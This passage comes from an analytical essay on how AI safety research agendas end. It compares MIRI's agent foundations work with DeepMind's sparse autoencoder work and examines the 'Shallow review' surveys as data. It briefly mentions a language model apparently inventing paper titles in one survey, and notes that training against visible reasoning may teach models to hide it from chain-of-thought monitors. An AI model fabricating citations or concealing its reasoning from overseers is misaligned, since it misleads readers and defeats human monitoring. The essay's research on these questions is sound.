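The December 2024 survey of the field listed MIRI's agent foundations work as inactive, with a note that some of the team were continuing elsewhere. The label was accurate for MIRI, but anyone who applied it to the research problems themselves would have concluded that the agenda had ended while some of its researchers were still working on it.

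One commenter on the June newsletter drafted an open letter against the closure but changed his mind after talking to the team. He thought the researchers would be better off in their own institution, where they could raise money and choose their problems without depending on leaders who had little hope for them. He was helping them find a legal home but said they had not yet settled on a leadership structure or a common agenda. Another commenter replied that they shouldn't try too hard to agree on an agenda, since individual researchers might do better by following their own ideas. On that view, the research could benefit even if the team broke up.

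Counts of published work are also an unreliable measure of how much research was done, because a group can change how much it publishes. For years MIRI kept its research private by default, fearing that some findings might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Demski wrote that secrecy had left him feeling burned out and had probably slowed the research, and that he now intended to publish more and hold research calls in public. As a hypothetical example, suppose a team obtains six results a year and publishes two. If it loses its funding and then obtains only three but publishes them all, its published output grows by half even though it is producing half as many results.

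### Setting the two cases side by side

| | SAEs at Google DeepMind | Agent foundations at MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The team's estimate of the method, after tests | The employer's support, after its leaders lost hope |
| The researchers | Kept their jobs and moved to new problems | Lost their jobs; some continued with the same problems |
| Evidence for the change | Published scores and a list of possible faults | A short explanation and comments by staff |
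| Work by others | Still active nine months later, with new tools | New mentees after about nine months; little other growth on record |

Other researchers kept working on the agenda with the published negative results, while money to pay researchers was hard to find for the agenda whose past results their employer praised. At face value, losing research jobs did more damage than looking less promising. This would fit the view that agendas die because they lack people and institutions. In the same discussion of MIRI's fundraiser, the employee who called the team a slam dunk made a similar point about MIRI's own projects. He thought they had a chance only when someone with a clear and ambitious vision owned them.

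The comparison is too uneven to support that conclusion by itself. SAE research had several well-staffed groups, so when the DeepMind team made that work a lower priority, the field lost one large contributor among many. MIRI's team made up a much larger share of a small field. Even if both agendas had lost the same amount of promise, SAE research would have been more likely to continue.

The two agendas also lost promise in different ways. DeepMind's tests showed that SAEs did badly at certain tasks, so researchers interested in other tasks could reasonably ignore the result. Short timelines threaten every slow theoretical agenda, so a researcher who shares MIRI's view has no better agenda to switch to within agent foundations. The speed of the change is also hard to compare, because DeepMind's researchers could start a new project the next day, while Demski first had to look for money.

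Funding may account for much of the remaining difference. Google paid for the negative results of Nanda's team, its change of direction and the SAEs it later gave away. Nobody gave MIRI's former team a similar period of secure funding in which to find successors. If Google had dismissed Nanda's team in March 2025, or a donor had paid Garrabrant's team for another five years, the contrast between the two agendas might look quite different.

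## Could records of many agendas settle the question?

One manager or one unlucky year can decide what happens to a single agenda. Across enough agendas, such accidents should average out, and any general tendency for exits to cause declines should become visible. The closest thing to a dataset is a survey of technical AI safety with editions for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Gavin compiled the first edition partly because the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why".

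### What the surveys record

A typical entry gives a summary of the agenda, the reason the work might help, some of the people involved, known criticisms, an estimate of staff numbers and a list of recent outputs. In 2023 Gavin included anything he had heard of that at least one person had recently been working on. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* calls an agenda "an odd unit", since it can be larger than one team and a researcher can belong to several agendas. Each entry took about an hour to compile in that edition and about two hours in the 2025 edition, which Arb Research produced.

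The staff numbers are mostly guesses, often in wide bands. In 2024 the compilers estimated that 10–50 full-time staff worked on sparse autoencoders, so a fall from 45 people to 12 would not have changed the estimate. They estimated more than 1,000 for iterative alignment that year and more than 500 "in some sense" the next, though AI companies are unlikely to have halved that work. The lead of one small theoretical agenda replaced an estimate of 1–10 with 2.

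An agenda's list of outputs could have grown even as the agenda shrank, because the compilers searched harder each year. They included about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, and *Methodology* attributes the increase to both a better search and a bigger field. The field grew by an estimated 20% a year, which would have raised the 300 links in 2024 to only 360 in 2025, so most of the rise probably came from the better search.

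An agenda's share of all links is a safer measure than its number of outputs. Sparse autoencoders had about 17 listed outputs in 2024 and 44 in 2025, which is between 5% and 6% of all links in both years. The share shows no sign of a collapse in the year when Nanda's team made the work a lower priority, but this is weak evidence because the 2025 edition covers papers from the end of November 2024 onwards, and some of those 44 outputs will predate the team's decision.

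A count of outputs is more reliable if someone also opens the links, because the entries can contain errors. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, someone from AE Studio, a company with its own entry, reported that all three of its listed papers had invented titles. The links led to real work under other names, but a listed criticism of the company's approach didn't seem to exist. The commenter suspected that a language model had introduced the errors.

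### Who is in the Graveyard?

The compilers put agendas "known to be inactive" in a section called the Graveyard. They keep a separate list for those that merely published nothing that year. The 2024 Graveyard included these entries:

| Entry | What it was | Sign that the work continued |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | An institution | None given |
| MIRI Agent Foundations | A team | A note that some members continued elsewhere |
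| OpenAI AGI Readiness Team | A team | A live entry headed "OpenAI AGI Readiness Mission Alignment" |
| "OpenAI Superalignment Team" | A name | Disputed in the comments |
| Fourteen people under "Old-school OpenAI" | Individuals | Jacob Hilton and Richard Ngo also appear under live agendas |
| Krueger Lab Cambridge | A university laboratory | A live entry for David Krueger's lab at Mila, a research institute in Montreal |
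| Alignment of Complex Systems Group's work on language model interactions | A line of research | None given |

Only the last entry is clearly an agenda in the sense of a goal and a set of problems. Four people had worked on it in 2023, and one of them, Jan Kulveit, appears under a different agenda in 2024. This small agenda may have ended because its people moved on, or they may have moved on because it had stalled. None of the entries includes a cause. A study that counted every entry as a failed agenda would include Krueger's change of university.

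The 2025 edition has the same mixture. Its Graveyard includes "Half of FAIR including JEPA". FAIR is Meta's AI research laboratory, and JEPA is a method of training a model to predict missing parts of its input in an abstract form. The Graveyard also includes "Science of Evals", the attempt to make tests of AI models more rigorous, with a note pointing to contrary evidence. Work on rigorous benchmarks appears elsewhere in the same edition. Arb Research says it also tracks "things which didn't pan out", but a reader can't tell from these labels whether the ideas failed or the people left.

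Whether agent foundations counts as ended depends heavily on the label. A year after MIRI's team was listed in the Graveyard, the research had an active entry with ten outputs, and Demski and Eisenstat were among the people named.

### Did Superalignment end?

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Both left OpenAI in 2024. The 2024 survey listed only the team's name in the Graveyard, and a reader asked whether the team itself was gone too.

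One of the compilers replied that although the staff had changed, some of the same people were continuing the agenda. The reader wasn't convinced, because press coverage had described the team as fully dissolved and the reader had seen no new work from OpenAI towards its stated goal. The compiler answered that OpenAI's Alignment Science team was continuing relevant work, and that others in the field were still pursuing the agenda. The reader immediately agreed with the last point.

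Tracking a team and tracking a goal answer different questions. Superalignment is a striking example of an agenda that ended when its champions left if a study tracks the team, but a study that tracks the goal wherever people pursue it would find two prominent exits and no obvious decline. It remained unclear whether the work continued inside OpenAI, where Arb Research later recorded "No named successor to Superalignment". But weak-to-strong generalisation, a method from the same programme in which weaker models supervise stronger ones, was still listed separately as active in 2025.

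The reader also mentioned Leike's claim that, even before the team dissolved, OpenAI had failed to provide the computing power it had publicly promised. If so, a lack of support may have both driven the leaders out and held back the project, but the entry has no way to record that possibility.

A careful study would therefore have two people independently classify every agenda, without knowing whether its champion had left, and report the results for teams and for problems side by side. If exits appear to end teams but not work on the problems, that is a useful finding in itself.

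### Lining up agendas by exit date

The natural design is an event study. It sets the clock to zero at each champion's exit, whatever the calendar year, and averages the work that other people did before and after. Agendas whose champions stayed provide the comparison, each with a matching date in place of an exit, as in the studies of deaths. For year *k*, the difference-in-differences is

gap(*k*) = change in papers by others where the champion left − change where the champion stayed

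with both changes measured from the same starting year. The invented figures below show two results that would favour different explanations.

| Gap in papers a year | 3 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before | 1 year after | 2 years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall follows the exit | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| Fall precedes the exit | 0 | −2 | −4 | −5 | −5 |

In the lower row, the number of papers fell by four before the champion left and by one afterwards. The exit can't have caused the earlier drop unless people saw it coming, so lost promise is the likelier explanation for it. The upper row fits the view that the exit caused the decline but doesn't prove it, because a champion who chooses when to leave may do so in the same month that a grant ends or a method fails.

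Both patterns depend on accurate dates, and publication lag makes a decline in work look later than it was. If contributors give up on the agenda in January, the champion leaves in June and papers take nine months to appear, publications won't drop until October, so the exit will seem to have come first.

Early disengagement has the opposite effect. Taylor had turned to other work months before MIRI announced that she was leaving. Anyone who stopped working on AAMLS in the meantime because it lacked a leader would seem, going by the official date, to have left before she did. An exit that colleagues expect can have the same effect. MIRI's agent foundations researchers, for example, lost months of work to the decision about their future.

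These errors won't reliably cancel, so a study needs better dates for both the work and the exit. First drafts, code changes and forum posts show when the work happened more accurately than publication dates do. For the exit, the study should record both when the champion stopped working on the agenda and when colleagues learned of it, then run the analysis with each date. If the answer depends on which exit date is used, the data can't support either explanation.

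Three yearly editions are too few to show a trend on both sides of an exit, which takes at least two readings before it and two after. The surveys would be more useful as an index, since a researcher could date the papers they list and count them by quarter. Arb Research has published its code and about 3,300 candidate links for the 2025 edition, which would save much of the work. In a reply to a reader, the team said it was thinking of updating the survey in real time.

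### How many agendas would it take?

Suppose that 60% of agendas decline after their champion leaves, and 30% decline over the same period when the champion stays. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, a study needs *n* agendas in each group:

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

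Here *p*₁ is 0.6, *p*₂ is 0.3 and *p̄* is their average, 0.45. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The result is (1.379 + 0.563)² ÷ 0.09, or just under 42, so the study needs 42 agendas with an exit and 42 without, 84 in all.

The 2025 survey covers about 70 agendas. Some have no champion, and most champions probably stay in any given year. If 14 of the 70 had lost their champions, a study would have only a little over an even chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, which is a large effect. If the true rates were 45% and 30%, the study would need about 163 agendas in each group.

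Adding the earlier editions helps less than it might seem to, because many of the same agendas recur. The agendas within one edition aren't independent either. Demski appears under both agent foundations and tiling agents, so his departure from the field would affect both entries, and a funder's change of mind could affect a dozen.

A study of 84 agendas could confirm that exits and declines go together without explaining why. A better test would use only agendas where other people were still working steadily at the exit date or the matched comparison date. If half of all agendas met that condition, the study would have to start with 168 to end up with 84.

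### The agendas nobody lists

The sample is also biased because the compilers left out work without a manifesto, which excluded agendas that never got beyond private drafts and conversations. In 2025 they tried to include early and hard-to-describe work but admitted that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". An agenda that starts in January and collapses by the summer may leave nothing to include in a December survey.

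Such gaps matter mainly because they probably affect the two groups unequally. A declining agenda stays on the list while its champion keeps publishing, but it may drop out of the records after the champion leaves. Suppose 50 agendas lose their champions and 30 of them decline, but half of those 30 vanish before anyone records them. The survey would show 15 declines among 35 agendas, or 43%, when the true rate was 60%. If the comparison group's rate stayed at 30% with nothing missing, the apparent effect of an exit would shrink from 30 percentage points to 13.

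Fame can also bias the sample in the opposite direction. The press covered the end of Superalignment because it was so prominent, but did not cover small agendas that continued after their founders left. A list compiled from memory would therefore include too many dramatic collapses.

The best protection is to settle the list of agendas first, then follow every one, even if its name changes. The 2023 edition could be the starting point, but AAMLS, impact measures and OpenAI's debate project had all lost advocates before it appeared.

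Agendas are hard to follow from one survey to the next. In 2023 a small group at Anthropic was working on "externalised reasoning oversight", which means having a model reason in plain English so that people can check its reasoning. The 2024 survey listed this among agendas without public outputs. In 2025 Arb Research listed 17 outputs under "chain of thought monitoring", which also uses a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but named none of the people from the 2023 entry. Searching for the agenda's original name would therefore suggest that work had stopped, when work on the same problem had grown rapidly.

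Even that match is debatable, because the earlier plan included penalising dangerous-looking reasoning during training, which, according to the 2025 entry, may teach models to disguise their reasoning. Someone has to decide whether an agenda survives when its successors distrust one of its methods.

### Records worth keeping

Better records could make a small sample more informative. The most valuable would be dated forecasts. Twice a year, the champion and the other contributors could each write down the probability that the agenda will reach a named result within two years. A study could then compare agendas whose contributors were equally hopeful before the exit, which is probably the closest anyone can get to comparing equally promising agendas.

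The estimates would also show who changed their mind first. If the champion's estimate drops from 40% to 10% before she leaves, and the other contributors' estimates drop in the same months, they probably all saw the same trouble. If the others stay at 40% until she leaves and then drop, her exit probably changed their minds. Contributors would have to hide their estimates from one another, or the estimates would mostly measure deference.

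Stopping conditions written before the results arrive are a useful check on hindsight. A team might agree to stop if its method hasn't beaten a simple baseline on unfamiliar data by December. If the method misses that target and the champion leaves in January, there is a strong case that the agenda failed first. If she leaves while the agenda is still meeting its targets, something other than prior failure probably ended it. But people whose salaries depend on an agenda have a strong incentive to set targets it can't miss.

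An exit note should say when the champion stopped work, when she told colleagues, why she stopped and which problems she still thinks somebody could solve. She would write more frankly if she left it with someone outside her employer, to be opened after a few years. Records of handover attempts matter just as much, and should show whom she approached, how long each person looked, what they tried and why they declined.

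The surveys are the closest thing to a place for such records, although their entries have no fields for confidence, stopping conditions, exit dates or handovers. The 2025 edition also dropped the funding totals that the 2024 edition had collected, which makes it harder to tell whether an agenda lost its champion or a grant. But according to *Methodology*, the compilers already ask people from most of the agendas that seem to have gone quiet about work the survey may have missed. In the same message, they could ask when the work stopped, why, and whether anyone had offered to take it over.
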